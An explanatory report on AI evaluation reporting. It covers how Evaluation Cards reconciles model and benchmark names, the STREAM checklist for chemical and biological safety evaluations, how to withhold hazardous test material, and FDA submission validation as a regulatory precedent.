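Two records can pass Every Eval Ever's validator and still be impossible to join, because contributors use different names for the same thing. One may call a model "gpt-4", another "gpt-4-0613" and a third "OpenAI GPT-4". A program that groups records by exact name will treat these as three models.

Merging all three can also be wrong. OpenAI used "gpt-4" for whichever dated version it was serving at the time and "gpt-4-0613" for the version of 13 June 2023. A score for "gpt-4" from May 2023 therefore belongs to an earlier version. Benchmark names are even less reliable, since "MMLU" can refer to different question subsets, versions and scoring rules.

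Evaluation Cards, which EvalEval launched in June 2026, is meant to reconcile the different names used for the same models and benchmarks in Every Eval Ever's records. That month it listed 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, little more than a quarter of the numbers that Batzner and colleagues had counted in May. Merging duplicate names probably explains part of the difference, but Evaluation Cards also contained only about half as many results.

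### From a raw name to an identifier

The software first splits each record into single scores, each with one model, one benchmark and one metric. It then converts the names to lower case and replaces spaces and punctuation with a single separator, so "MMLU-Pro", "mmlu pro" and "mmlu/pro" become identical. It also separates version labels from names, and it separates numbers from metrics, so pass@5 becomes the metric pass@k with k = 5.

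Next, it looks up each name in a table of known aliases and stops at the first match:

1. the name exactly as the contributor wrote it
2. the cleaned name
3. the name without certain known endings, such as a label for a compressed copy of a model

If nothing matches, the software keeps the original name and lists it for a person to review.

Cleaning up model names turns "OpenAI GPT-4" and "openai/gpt-4" into the same string, but a bare "gpt-4" needs an entry in the alias table. Removing suffixes that mark compressed versions is riskier, because it merges their results with the original model's, and compression can lower a model's score. The software keeps the original name beside the new identifier, so an analyst can undo the merge.

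The software files scores for a dated version under the product name and stores the date as the variant, so a score for "openai/gpt-4o-2024-11-20" goes under openai/gpt-4o with the variant 2024-11-20. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Evaluation Researchers* advises researchers to cite the model's identifier and the date of the database snapshot. Citations should also include the variant, because the snapshot date doesn't identify which version of GPT-4o an evaluator tested.

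The project's developers checked the matching by hand on random samples of 200 models, 200 benchmarks and 200 metrics. The software was right for 98.3 percent of models, 86.7 percent of metrics and only 77.4 percent of benchmarks. (With exactly 200 names, every percentage would be a multiple of 0.5, so they presumably left some names out.) If the errors were independent, all three names would be right for

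0.983 × 0.867 × 0.774 = 0.66,

or about two-thirds of scores. The real share may be higher, because the samples gave rare names the same weight as common ones, which are probably easier to match. On new data it may be lower, because the developers had refined their rules on the same data they used for the test.

If the software mistakenly treats two different benchmarks as one, two evaluators can appear to disagree when they ran different tests. Nobody will notice that two evaluators ran the same test if the software treats it as two benchmarks.

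### The five-level path

After matching the names, Evaluation Cards places each score on a path with five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. Suppose a results table lists a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH", a set of competition mathematics problems. "MATH" could refer to the full test set of 5,000 problems or to MATH-500, a popular selection of 500. The table below shows one possible reading of that score, next to a real score for GPT-4o from Stanford's HELM.

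| Level | What it identifies | GPT-5, 0.994 | GPT-4o, 0.713 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related tests | MATH | HELM |
| Composite | A suite of several benchmarks | None | HELM Capabilities |
| Benchmark | A single test | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro |
| Split | The part of the test used | All 500 problems | Not stated |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy | "COT correct" |

GPT-5 solved 497 of 500 problems if the score came from the subset, or 4,970 of 5,000 if it came from the full test set. The full-set result would be much stronger evidence that its true error rate is below 1 percent.

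In June, Evaluation Cards listed GPT-5 scores on MATH-500 from three organisations, ranging from 84.7 percent on LLM Stats to 98.9 percent on Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The evaluators may have used different amounts of reasoning. The software might also have mistakenly filed one score from the full MATH set under MATH-500. Someone would have to check the original sources before concluding that the organisations disagree.

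The HELM record for GPT-4o contained scores on five benchmarks and a "Mean score" of 0.634. Evaluation Cards marks the mean as a summary and leaves it out of overall averages, roughly as a reviewer of Every Eval Ever had requested. Evaluation Cards also lists the MMLU-Pro score alongside other evaluators' MMLU-Pro scores but keeps the link to HELM.

It also keeps HELM's name for the metric, "COT correct", which indicates that the model reasoned step by step (chain of thought) before answering. Renaming it "accuracy" would hide this. But if another evaluator used the same method and called the result "accuracy", the two scores stay under different names.

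EvalEval doesn't always use the levels consistently. The EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart* classifies MMLU-Pro as a composite in the MMLU family, but the GPT-4o record lists it as a single benchmark within HELM. The total number of benchmarks or composites would therefore depend on which classification is used.

### Descriptions of benchmarks

An identifier is more useful if it leads to a description of what it identifies. In *BenchmarkCards*, Sokol, Daly and colleagues (2024) proposed a standard format for describing a benchmark's objectives, methods, data sources and limitations. They concluded from studies with benchmark creators and users that these cards can make benchmarks easier to choose.

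Writing benchmark cards by hand takes a lot of work, so Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues automated it in *Auto-BenchmarkCard* (2025). Their software collects information from a catalogue of benchmarks, the benchmark's Hugging Face page and the paper that introduced the benchmark. A language model writes the card from this material, and another tool adds a list of risks that the benchmark may be relevant to.

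The software then checks the card. A language model breaks the text into single claims, and a search finds the passages in the sources that are relevant to each one. Each claim gets a score from 0 to 1, where near 1 means the sources support the claim, near 0 means they contradict it, and 0.5 means they are inconclusive. A language model rewrites the parts of the card with low scores, or a person corrects them.

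This check can't detect omissions. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of a benchmark mainly in English and Spanish, with some questions about Portuguese. A card that listed only Portuguese would pass, because the sources mention Portuguese.

A card can also be accurate but describe a different set of questions from the one the model answered. In an example from Evaluation Cards, the model Kimi K2 Thinking scored 0.8434 on GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 science questions from the larger GPQA benchmark. The software attached the card for GPQA, which lists 448 questions. But the unrounded score, 0.843434…, is exactly 167/198. A reader who used the number on the card would calculate a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points instead of 5.1.

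### How the four signals work

Evaluation Cards adds four signals to help readers judge a score: reproducibility, completeness, provenance and comparability. It gives no grades and sets no pass mark. The current formulas are in the EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed*.

The reproducibility signal checks whether a record includes the settings needed to repeat the run. For a result r and a set of required fields f, the June version computed

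G(r) = 1 − ∏ pop(f, r),

where pop is 1 for a field with a value and 0 for an empty one. A single empty field makes the product 0 and G equal to 1, which flags the result. The required fields were temperature and the maximum number of tokens, with additional fields for agents.

This unfairly penalized records such as LLaMA 65B's 48.8 percent on MMLU, which has no temperature to report. By November, EvalEval had replaced the fields with eight items. The harness, its version and the test set apply to every run. Decoding settings, reasoning budget, output length, context handling and number of attempts apply only to certain kinds of run, so the LLaMA record would now need only the first three items.

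The new rule is better, but an evaluator can pass it with partial disclosure. Disclosing any one decoding setting counts as disclosing them all, so an evaluator can omit the temperature and still pass. EvalEval's guide for researchers also lists prompts and random seeds under this signal, but the formula checks neither.

Completeness measures how well a benchmark is documented. It is the average score across 28 fields. Most fields score 1 if they have a value and 0 if not, but a field with several parts gets partial credit, such as 0.5 if two of its four parts are present.

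Provenance shows whether a score was produced by the model's developer, an independent evaluator or both together, and whether anyone else reported one. It also includes the risks listed on the benchmark's card. The formula counts records rather than organisations, so two records from the same laboratory would make it look as if several parties had reported the score.

Comparability compares reported scores for the same model, benchmark and metric. The software flags them if

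(highest score − lowest score) / (range of the metric) > 0.05.

The MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B differ by (63.7 − 48.8)/100 = 0.149, so the software would flag them. It compares scores from different setups used by one party and scores from different parties.

The 5 percent threshold does not depend on the number of questions. On a test with 30 questions, a difference of two correct answers is 6.7 percentage points and triggers the flag, although it could easily be due to chance. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, a difference of about 560 correct answers is only 4 percentage points, so it does not trigger the flag.

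Readers of the default page may also miss the disagreement, because the page shows the median when a model has several scores on a benchmark. If the two scores above were the only ones, LLaMA 65B would get 56.25, which no harness produced. This fits poorly with the principle in the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* that results from developers and independent evaluators are "never silently merged". The more detailed Researcher View lists the scores separately.

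### What the June audit found

The developers applied the signals to the whole database in June 2026. Their four main findings have different denominators:

| Finding | Share | Counted over |
|---|---|---|
| At least one reproducibility field is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark path and metric |
| Median completeness of documentation | 10.7% | 635 benchmarks |
| Only one party reports a score | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
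| Scores differ by more than the threshold | 51.9% | 181 groups with the same model, benchmark and metric, and scores from several organisations |

The maximum number of tokens was missing in 95.6 percent of combinations and the temperature in 93.9 percent. Among 180 pairs with scores from both developers and independent evaluators, the developers' records contained none of the basic reproducibility fields, while the independent records contained 16.6 percent of them on average.

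EvalEval gave a lower figure of 78 percent by November, but the definition had changed and the database had grown, so the drop doesn't mean that evaluators had become more open.

A completeness of 10.7 percent corresponds to three of the 28 fields. This low figure mostly reflects how few cards EvalEval's software had produced, rather than how much benchmark makers had published. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 scores, those with a card scored 93 percent on completeness and the rest scored 11 percent. If the software produced cards of similar quality for another 110 benchmarks, more than half would have one, and the median would rise sharply even if benchmark makers published nothing new.

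About 900 pairs had scores from more than one party, and the audit found a large difference in 7.2 percent of them, or about 65 pairs. It also found large differences in 94 of the 181 groups, or 51.9 percent. The first rate is probably lower because many of the 900 pairs had no two scores on the same metric, and the software counted those pairs as having no difference.

The 51.9 percent may be misleading because the published formula treats all independent evaluators as one party, so it would detect differences only between types of evaluator, such as a developer and an outsider. This would be consistent with the 180 pairs that had scores from both types. Matching errors could also account for some of the differences. On MMLU-Pro, for example, the audit reports 20.9 percent for "Llama 3.2" from Hugging Face and 61.8 percent from Arcadia Impact, another evaluator. Llama 3.2 comes in several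 sizes, from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two evaluators may have tested different models.

The project's counts vary slightly. It gives the number of results as both 101,843 and 101,955, and the number of interviews behind the design as both 10 and 12. Its account of removing duplicate benchmarks starts with 555 names, merges 15 pairs and ends with 635, which suggests that the developers added benchmarks later. These discrepancies don't change the main findings.

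### When a benchmark changes but keeps its name

Even perfect matching would not solve the problem that benchmarks change. FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI, is a set of difficult mathematics problems, the hardest of which are in Tier 4. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update addressed errors in 42 percent of all problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which reduced the total from 50 to 43.

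Scores normally cover only the private problems, which excludes two public ones in Tier 4, so the new denominator is 41. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports an earlier test in which GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems, or 13 percent. If it solved no others, its score would rise to 15 percent if all six were still in the test, or fall to 10 percent if Epoch AI had removed two of them. The model might also do better or worse on the corrected problems. The old score therefore can't be converted into a new one without rerunning the test or at least examining the individual answers.

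Epoch AI now labels the versions v1 and v2, which makes this change easy to spot. But v1 had already changed in January 2026 without getting a new name, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI regraded the saved answers and found that five model configurations had answered correctly. Another had a faulty problem statement, so Epoch AI corrected it and reran the problem for every model with a score above 10 percent. GPT-5.2 Pro got both problems right, which presumably raised its score by about four percentage points. Records for that model from before and after the corrections could therefore have different scores under the same version name.

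The path in Evaluation Cards has no level for versions, and the software can separate a version label from a name only if the contributor included one. Giving each correction a minor version number would solve the problem if evaluators copied that number into their records. Until then, the date of the test is the best substitute.

Indexes that combine several benchmarks are even harder to compare over time. Artificial Analysis has rescaled its Intelligence Index between versions, so a lower score on a newer version doesn't necessarily mean a weaker model. Suppose a model scores 90, 80, 70 and 40 on the four tests in an index, for an average of 70. If the publisher replaces the easiest test with a harder one on which the model scores 30, the average drops to 55, though the model hasn't changed. A record of an index score therefore needs to include the index version and, ideally, the component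 scores.

### Who could maintain the names?

Clinical researchers can rely on institutions such as NCI and ICH to maintain their lists of terms. AI evaluators have no such institution, and it isn't obvious that one organisation should maintain the names of all models, benchmarks and metrics. Only the developer knows which version of a model a product name referred to on a given day, and only a benchmark's makers know about every correction to its questions. Nobody owns metrics such as accuracy or pass@k, so a neutral group would have to define them.

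EvalEval is currently the closest thing to a neutral group, because it already maintains a table of aliases and a procedure for changing its format. Important changes require a written proposal and 21 days for comments. After a change that breaks existing uses, the old and new versions must both work for at least 90 days. Maintainers must declare a conflict of interest if a proposal affects their employer's model or benchmark.

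However, volunteers run the project. If fewer than two active maintainers remain, it will stop all work except security fixes and corrections until it finds more. That arrangement is acceptable for a research tool but too fragile for a vocabulary that regulators depend on. A public agency such as NIST could offer more stability but would probably be slower, since NIST doesn't appear to have finalised the evaluation guidance it drafted in January 2026.

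Identifiers need to be assigned quickly because new benchmarks and models appear all the time. Evaluation Cards listed 62 benchmark families in June and 93 in November, about six more a month. Some of the additions were probably old benchmarks that contributors had only just added, but each still needed an identifier. New models need identifiers on the day of release, because developers and evaluators publish scores immediately. A committee that met twice a year would act too late, after people had already started using several names for the same model or benchmark.

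A workable arrangement would let developers and benchmark makers issue identifiers immediately, provided they give every changed version a new identifier and never reuse an old one. The neutral group could then take months to agree on definitions of metrics, link duplicate names and mark benchmarks that people should no longer use. Evaluation Cards already has a field for whether a benchmark is still current, but in June it was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

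## Reporting safety evaluations and deciding what to withhold

Knowing exactly which model, benchmark and metric a score belongs to may not be enough to judge whether the model is dangerous. Developers test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before they decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Outsiders can check that decision only if they know how the developer used the score to reach it. But developers can't publish everything, because some of the test material would help people who want to cause harm.

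### What a score of 55 percent leaves open

Suppose a developer reports that its model correctly answered 55 of 100 multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Whether this is worrying depends partly on the threat the developer has in mind. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) gives the example of a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Specialised laboratory techniques would be a major barrier for them, so a model that gave expert advice on these techniques would be a concern. The same advice would matter much less to a government laboratory that already employed virologists.

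Not all evaluators start by identifying a threat. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, whether they should was still an open question when the International Network's members met in San Diego in late 2025. One reason is that some tests, such as public benchmarks, aren't designed to measure risk. But a developer who uses a test to argue that a model is safe probably has to specify what it is safe from.

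The developer also has to decide which scores would change its plans. In the STREAM example, the developer registers in advance with an outside body that a score below 60 percent would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting skills. Human novices score 60 percent, and answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score of 60 percent or more would be only weak evidence of danger and would lead to further tests.

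A developer who picked the threshold after seeing the 55 could choose one that the model had stayed under. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network's guide for independent evaluators, therefore includes preregistration. Evaluators document and approve the experiments, and even draft the report of the results, before they start setting up the model. For a more practical reason, INESIA, France's AI evaluation institute, advises evaluators with limited resources to begin by asking which results would change the next step, according to UK AISI.

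The score of 55 is slightly below the threshold of 60. With 100 questions, its 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 45 to 64 percent, so the model's performance on similar questions could well be above 60. The score would have to be 50 or lower for the whole interval to fall below the threshold.

The novices' 60 percent is also a measurement, and NAAIMES calls for such baselines to be statistically robust. Readers also need to know who the participants were. McCaslin and colleagues point out that some model reports claim a model scores "above human average" without clearly defining the humans' expertise. The test conditions matter too, since undergraduates given ten minutes and no internet access would score lower than those given a day and a library.

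Elicitation could change the conclusion. Suppose the developer ran the test with the safeguards on, and the model refused 30 of the 100 questions. It got 55 of the other 70 right, or 79 percent. If it would have done equally well on the questions it refused, its knowledge is far above the novices' level, and anyone who got around the safeguards could use that knowledge.

How often users can try also matters. ISED, the Canadian government department that published the Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance, distinguishes tests of a single attempt from tests in which users ask for the same thing in hundreds of ways. If a safeguard fails on 1 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 200 times has a chance of

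1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87

of getting through at least once. A developer could accurately report that the safeguard works 99 percent of the time, and a determined attacker would still probably succeed.

### STREAM's 28 criteria

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a checklist for the model reports, also called system cards, that developers publish with new models. Version 1 covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its three lead authors each extended an earlier checklist for such reports, merged their drafts, and revised the result after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

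| Group | Criteria | What the developer has to report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat, the scores that would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability, and a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, and how people or models graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards and the elicitation techniques |
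| Model performance | 3 | Typical or maximum scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would refute it, forecasts, time for review, and disagreements |

The last group has the least in common with what a results file contains. A developer has to report how much time its staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed with the interpretation. Both could matter a great deal, because developers often run these tests under commercial deadlines. In an Every Eval Ever record, a contributor would probably have to put the review time, the threat and the threshold in the free-form additional details.

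Information counts only if it is in the model report. If a benchmark's makers published a human baseline in their own paper, a developer who doesn't repeat it gets no credit. This rule is useful because developers sometimes change a benchmark before using it. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, from multiple-choice to open-ended, which made it harder. Human scores on the original version would have been a poor comparison. A file format could avoid the repetition by linking each result to a description of the exact version of the test, and software could then copy the baseline into the report.

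McCaslin and colleagues tried to make the criteria hard to satisfy with empty phrases. They chose specific questions, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, over vague ones, such as whether the report describes how the test was developed. They also wrote a model answer for every criterion and a three-page template for developers to fill in. Many of the answers took only a few sentences, so reporting should take little work compared with running the test.

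### Grading a report

A grader gives one point for each criterion that a report satisfies, half a point for partial compliance and nothing otherwise. Suppose the developer of the virology example writes only that the model got 55 percent on all 100 questions of a multiple-choice virology test, that novices got 60 percent, and that the model therefore lacks expert laboratory skills. On a plain reading, this would earn 1.5 of 4 points on the following criteria:

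| Criterion | Needed for half a point | Needed for a full point | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | The capability, the kind of attacker, the means of attack and the help the attacker would need | Why the test suits this threat, and any major limitations | 0 |
| Meaning of the score | Whether the score is strong evidence either way | The relevant score ranges, the reasons for them, and whether the developer set them in advance | 0.5 |
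| Sample question | One question with an answer, with parts blacked out if necessary | Whether the question is typical of the test | 0 |
| Number of questions | How many the model faced | If these were only a selection, the size of the full test and the method of selection | 1 |

No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only if people graded the answers, some only if a model did, and others depend on whether there is a human baseline. The virology test has a fixed answer key and a human baseline, so 20 criteria apply. If a language model had graded open-ended answers, 23 would. Ten points would be 50 percent in the first case and 43 percent in the second, so readers should compare reports by percentage rather than points. Percentages still count every omission equally, however serious, so a developer could lose as much for omitting a forecast as for omitting the threat.

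McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two recent model reports with a nearly final version of STREAM to see whether graders would agree, and then clarified its wording. They also tried the criteria on several existing reports. These trials tested the checklist and did not rank developers.

STREAM measures only how well a developer reports its tests, so a high grade isn't evidence that a model is safe. A developer could earn full marks for thoroughly describing a badly flawed test, but the description would give outside experts enough information to find the flaws.

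### Audit Cards, CONSORT and enforcement

Other reporting proposals differ mainly in what they cover. Audit Cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, describe the circumstances of an evaluation, including the evaluator's computing resources and access to data, and independent checks such as peer review and audit trails. The Foundation Model Transparency Report, an earlier proposal, covers prompting methods, fine-tuning and code, along with findings from internal and outside evaluators. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist includes the limitations of agent benchmarks and what their makers did about them.

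An Audit Card would complement a STREAM report. Suppose an outside evaluator had only enough computing power to run each virology question once, with a single prompt. The STREAM report would list the number of runs and the elicitation techniques. The Audit Card would add that the evaluator had little computing power, so readers could tell that an evaluator with more might well have got a higher score from the same model.

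The best-known model for such checklists is CONSORT, which researchers use to report randomised clinical trials, including how they assigned patients to treatments and how many dropped out. CONSORT applies to the written report, whereas CDISC's standards apply to the data files. McCaslin and colleagues cite it as a precedent, among other reporting standards that have helped their fields, but don't try to measure its effect. The effect would be hard to isolate because trial reports could have improved over the years for other reasons, and journals that require a checklist may be more careful in other ways.

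STREAM might not work as well for AI developers as CONSORT has for medical journals. A journal editor can refuse to publish a trial report until the authors fill the gaps. Conferences can similarly require researchers to follow the Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist before they present, and McCaslin and colleagues consider it perhaps the most successful checklist in that field. But an AI developer publishes its own model report on its own schedule, and it risks only criticism for leaving out information that no law requires.

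### How flexible should a template be?

The International Network's members agree that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists. They also agree that report templates help make evaluations transparent and repeatable, but UK AISI reports that the members couldn't agree in San Diego on how flexible a template should be.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has produced an evaluation report template, which ISED links to as an example. The centre, renamed in 2026, leads unclassified US government evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its evaluations are therefore a good test of whether one template can cover very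 different kinds of results. The results of a multiple-choice biology test can be reported as the number of questions and the percentage answered correctly, while those of a cyber defence test might include a list of targets and a description of how far an attacker got.

Canada's guidance favours flexibility. ISED expects evaluators to use templates more often, but warns that rigid ones could encourage gaming or limit innovation. It proposes a short minimum for all evaluations:

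- the purpose of the test and the uses it is relevant to
- the method
- the model and its settings
- the uncertainty and limitations
- any conflicts of interest

Beyond this, the expected detail should depend on how risky the system is. The draft of NIST AI 800-2 also has a section on reporting, but it covers only automated benchmark tests.

STREAM's criteria don't include conflicts of interest, perhaps because it is aimed mainly at developers' own reports, where the interest is obvious. Canada's minimum is meant for all kinds of evaluators, including outside firms, and readers might not know about those firms' relationships with the developer. However, it doesn't include a threshold for action or the time available for review. A sensible template would combine the two, perhaps with a small fixed core for every evaluation and extra sections for particular kinds, such as biological tests or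 attacks on safeguards.

### Who may see what

Canada's guidance starts from a presumption of openness and then makes exceptions. ISED lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold: hazardous content, such as detailed questions and answers about making weapons; methods for getting around safeguards; and test questions that could end up in a model's training data. It also distinguishes three audiences, namely the public, trusted bodies such as governments and evaluation networks, and the system's developer or owner. Applied to the three kinds of material, the guidance works out roughly like this:

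| Material | Public | Trusted bodies | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous questions and answers | How the evaluator built and checked the test, with metadata and perhaps invented examples | The contents, after vetting and if they need them | The contents, under the same conditions |
| Attack methods | A general description of the setup | The methods, sent securely | The methods, so that it can fix the weakness |
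| Private test questions | A description, and perhaps some of the questions | The questions, if they are to run the test | Scores, but preferably not the questions |

A file format should list, for each withheld item, the audiences that may see it. A single scale of secrecy, with levels such as "public", "restricted" and "secret", can't represent the distinctions in the table. A developer needs the details of a successful attack more than almost anyone, but it should be the last to receive private test questions, because it could train its next model on them. If it had clearance for "secret" material because it needed the attack methods, it would get the test questions as well.

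Developers can also train on leaked questions indirectly, by using a released test to generate similar questions and training on those. ISED therefore concludes that evaluators have to withhold a large share of a test to reduce contamination substantially. How large a share is still under debate. One solution is for an independent body to hold the questions and run the tests itself. NIST (2026) announced a programme in July in which model providers learn how their models compare with others on the same data, while the data stay out of training. The programme is still small, with three tests and results from a single model at launch, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Overview & Road Map v1.0*.

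Evaluators can often black out part of a document and publish the rest. McCaslin and colleagues demonstrate this with an invented question about modifying a pathogen. They hide the pathogen, the genetic changes and the laboratory steps, but leave the question's structure and the approximate length of the hidden passages visible. They also give its difficulty as the 54th percentile. Readers learn that the test requires long technical answers and that the example is of typical difficulty, without learning how to do anything dangerous.

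Summaries can be sensitive too. If a developer published scores for each stage of making a weapon, for example, an attacker could see which stages the model was most useful for. Evaluators therefore have to consider what someone could infer from all the published parts together, as well as from each one.

### Marking omissions in a file

An evaluator with a hazardous test can simply leave out Every Eval Ever's optional item file, but readers then lose the score for each question, which they need in order to allow for repeated or faulty questions. It would be better to hide only the question and the answer. A public entry for one question might look like this:

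| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Question number and attempt | 23, first attempt |
| Score | 0 |
| Question text | Withheld |
| Who may see it | Vetted government institutes |
| Reason | Hazardous content |
| Description | Multiple-choice question on laboratory technique, of average difficulty |
| Checksum | A code computed from the full text |
| Outside review | The body that read the full text, and the date |

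The reason for omitting a value should come from a controlled vocabulary. Otherwise an empty field, which is already ambiguous, could also mean that the evaluator is withholding something. Clinical data uses NOT DONE in this way to mark a skipped measurement. The list for AI evaluations would need "not recorded", "not applicable", the three Canadian reasons for withholding, and probably trade secrecy, since STREAM doesn't require developers to reveal proprietary methods. Trade secrecy should have its own term because it protects the company, while the other reasons for withholding protect the public or the test. A separate term would also let readers count how often each developer uses it.

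A government institute that receives the question a year later can use the checksum to confirm that the text has not changed. This would stop an evaluator from secretly replacing a weak question with a better one before an inspection.

An ordinary checksum can reveal the withheld text, however. Suppose an evaluator publishes a multiple-choice question with only the pathogen's name and the correct answer blacked out, along with a checksum of the full text and answer. If there are 200 plausible pathogens and four possible answers, a reader can use a computer to test all 800 combinations in less than a second and find the one that matches the checksum. Every Eval Ever's sample_hash, which covers the prompt and the correct answer, has this weakness if evaluators black out only a small part. Evaluators can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before computing the checksum, and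 giving the string only to people who may see the text.

### When secrecy hides a weak test

A developer can, however, use safety as an excuse to hide a poor test. Companies in other industries have hidden inconvenient evidence. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Private tests can also contain honest mistakes. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems in FrontierMath. Most of the benchmark's problems are private, so outsiders had little chance of finding the errors.

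Weak tests are especially dangerous in safety evaluations because they tend to make a model look safe. If a tester uses poor prompts, leaves the safeguards on or cuts off long answers, the score falls. The developer hopes for a low score, so it has less reason to find and fix these mistakes than it would in a test of mathematical ability.

Security concerns can't justify most of the gaps in model reports. Disclosing the number of questions in a test, the number of runs, the human volunteers' level of education or the date the developer chose a threshold wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Readers have good reason to be suspicious when a report omits such details, even if the developer cites security.

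STREAM lets a developer leave out really hazardous details without losing points if the developer confirms that it gave them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body provides a statement about them for the report. The statement is more useful if it describes what the body checked. A statement that the body received the questions would show only that they exist. If it said that the body had read a random sample, found the answers correct and considered the test relevant to the threat, it would be real evidence of the test's quality.

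Even a small random sample can expose a bad test. If 42 percent of the questions have errors, as in FrontierMath, a reviewer who checks five of them will come across at least one faulty question with a probability of about

1 − 0.58⁵ = 0.93,

assuming that the reviewer can recognise the errors. In advanced mathematics or virology, this takes an expert. If only 5 percent of the questions are faulty, the reviewer would need to check about 53 to have a similar chance.

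The reviewer's independence is harder to secure. A firm paid by the developer has an obvious reason to be lenient. A government institute has a weaker reason if it depends on the developer's goodwill for access to models. NIST's centre, for example, works through voluntary agreements with developers. The public statement should therefore disclose who chose the reviewer, who paid, what the reviewer saw and whether the developer could veto the wording. None of this information is hazardous, so a format could require all four fields and make them public.

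## Submitting evaluation results to regulators

A developer has little reason to disclose who paid its outside reviewer unless someone can reject the report for omitting this. The FDA can reject incomplete drug applications. Its software checks each one before a scientist reads it, and if certain files are missing, the FDA treats the application as not received. The European Union now has rules on what AI developers must report, but no comparable check on evaluation results.

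### What a drug company sends

A drug application is a folder of files organized by the electronic Common Technical Document (eCTD), a structure regulators and companies agreed on through ICH. It has five modules: regional forms, summaries, manufacturing quality, animal and laboratory studies, and clinical studies. The SDTM and ADaM tables from the blood-pressure trial would go in the fifth module, with the written study report.

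An application can grow for years as the company sends numbered batches that can add, replace or delete files. Each batch therefore includes an index that lists every file's title, location and checksum, and whether the file is new or changes an earlier one. A study tagging file links each file to its study and labels the file's contents, for example as SDTM data.

FDA's drug centre receives too many submissions to check by hand. The agency reports that the centre received 429,879 in the year to September 2025, about 361,000 of them in the eCTD format.

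The FDA Data Standards Catalog lists the data standards that FDA accepts and requires. Because companies have to follow the catalog, FDA can adopt a new version of a standard by updating the catalog. FDA also examines candidates before listing them. In 2025 it made 17 assessments of data models, technical documents and term lists, including versions of SDTM that CDISC was still developing.

### Which errors stop a submission

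Each automatic check has a severity level, which determines what happens to a submission that fails it. FDA's *Specifications for eCTD Validation Criteria*, in the version of October 2025, defines three levels:

| Severity | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | FDA considers the submission not received, and the company has to resubmit | The index lists a file that isn't there |
| Medium | FDA might consider it received, and staff have to look further | A study's identifier differs between two files |
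| Low | FDA will probably consider it received | A file's checksum doesn't match the index |

The low rating for a wrong checksum is surprising, since a mismatch can mean that the company sent the wrong file or that the file is corrupt. It can also mean only that someone miscalculated the checksum, and FDA leaves it to the company to find out which.

Four of the high-severity rules concern study data. In simplified form, they are:

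- Rule 1734: each study needs a small table called ts.xpt that gives its start date.
- Rule 1735: the data tables and their Define-XML files need the correct labels.
- Rule 1736: SDTM data must include a table of participants' demographics, ADaM data must include the table of facts about each participant, and both need a Define-XML file.
- Rule 1789: a study tagging file must cover every file in a study's section.

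If the programmer on the blood-pressure trial forgot the Define-XML file for the analysis tables, FDA would reject the submission even if every measurement in it were correct. If the programmer instead changed a reading from 128 to 218, the submission would pass all four rules. A submission with no vital-signs table would also pass, because the rules require few tables by name, though a reviewer would soon notice that the main result had no data behind it.

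The start date is compulsory for a practical reason. It determines whether the company had to use the standards for that study at all.

### Five years from duty to rejection

According to FDA, standardised data became compulsory in stages, depending on when a study started:

| Type of study | Compulsory if the study started after |
|---|---|
| Clinical studies in applications to sell a drug or biological product | 17 December 2016 |
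| Animal and laboratory studies in applications to sell a product, at the drug centre | 17 December 2016 |
| Animal and laboratory studies in commercial applications to begin human trials, at the drug centre | 17 December 2017 |
| Animal and laboratory studies at the centre for biological products | 15 March 2023 |

Before it began rejecting submissions, FDA measured how many would fail. FDA reported that 21.6 percent of the applications it received in 2018 broke rule 1734 or rule 1736, compared with an average of 32 percent in previous years. It clarified the criteria before enforcing them, and added examples of typical failures and a worksheet companies could use to check their own files.

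According to an FDA presentation to companies, rejections began on 15 September 2021, nearly five years after the first start date in the table. The failure rate had fallen substantially before then. Companies may have been preparing for enforcement, or they may have had more practice.

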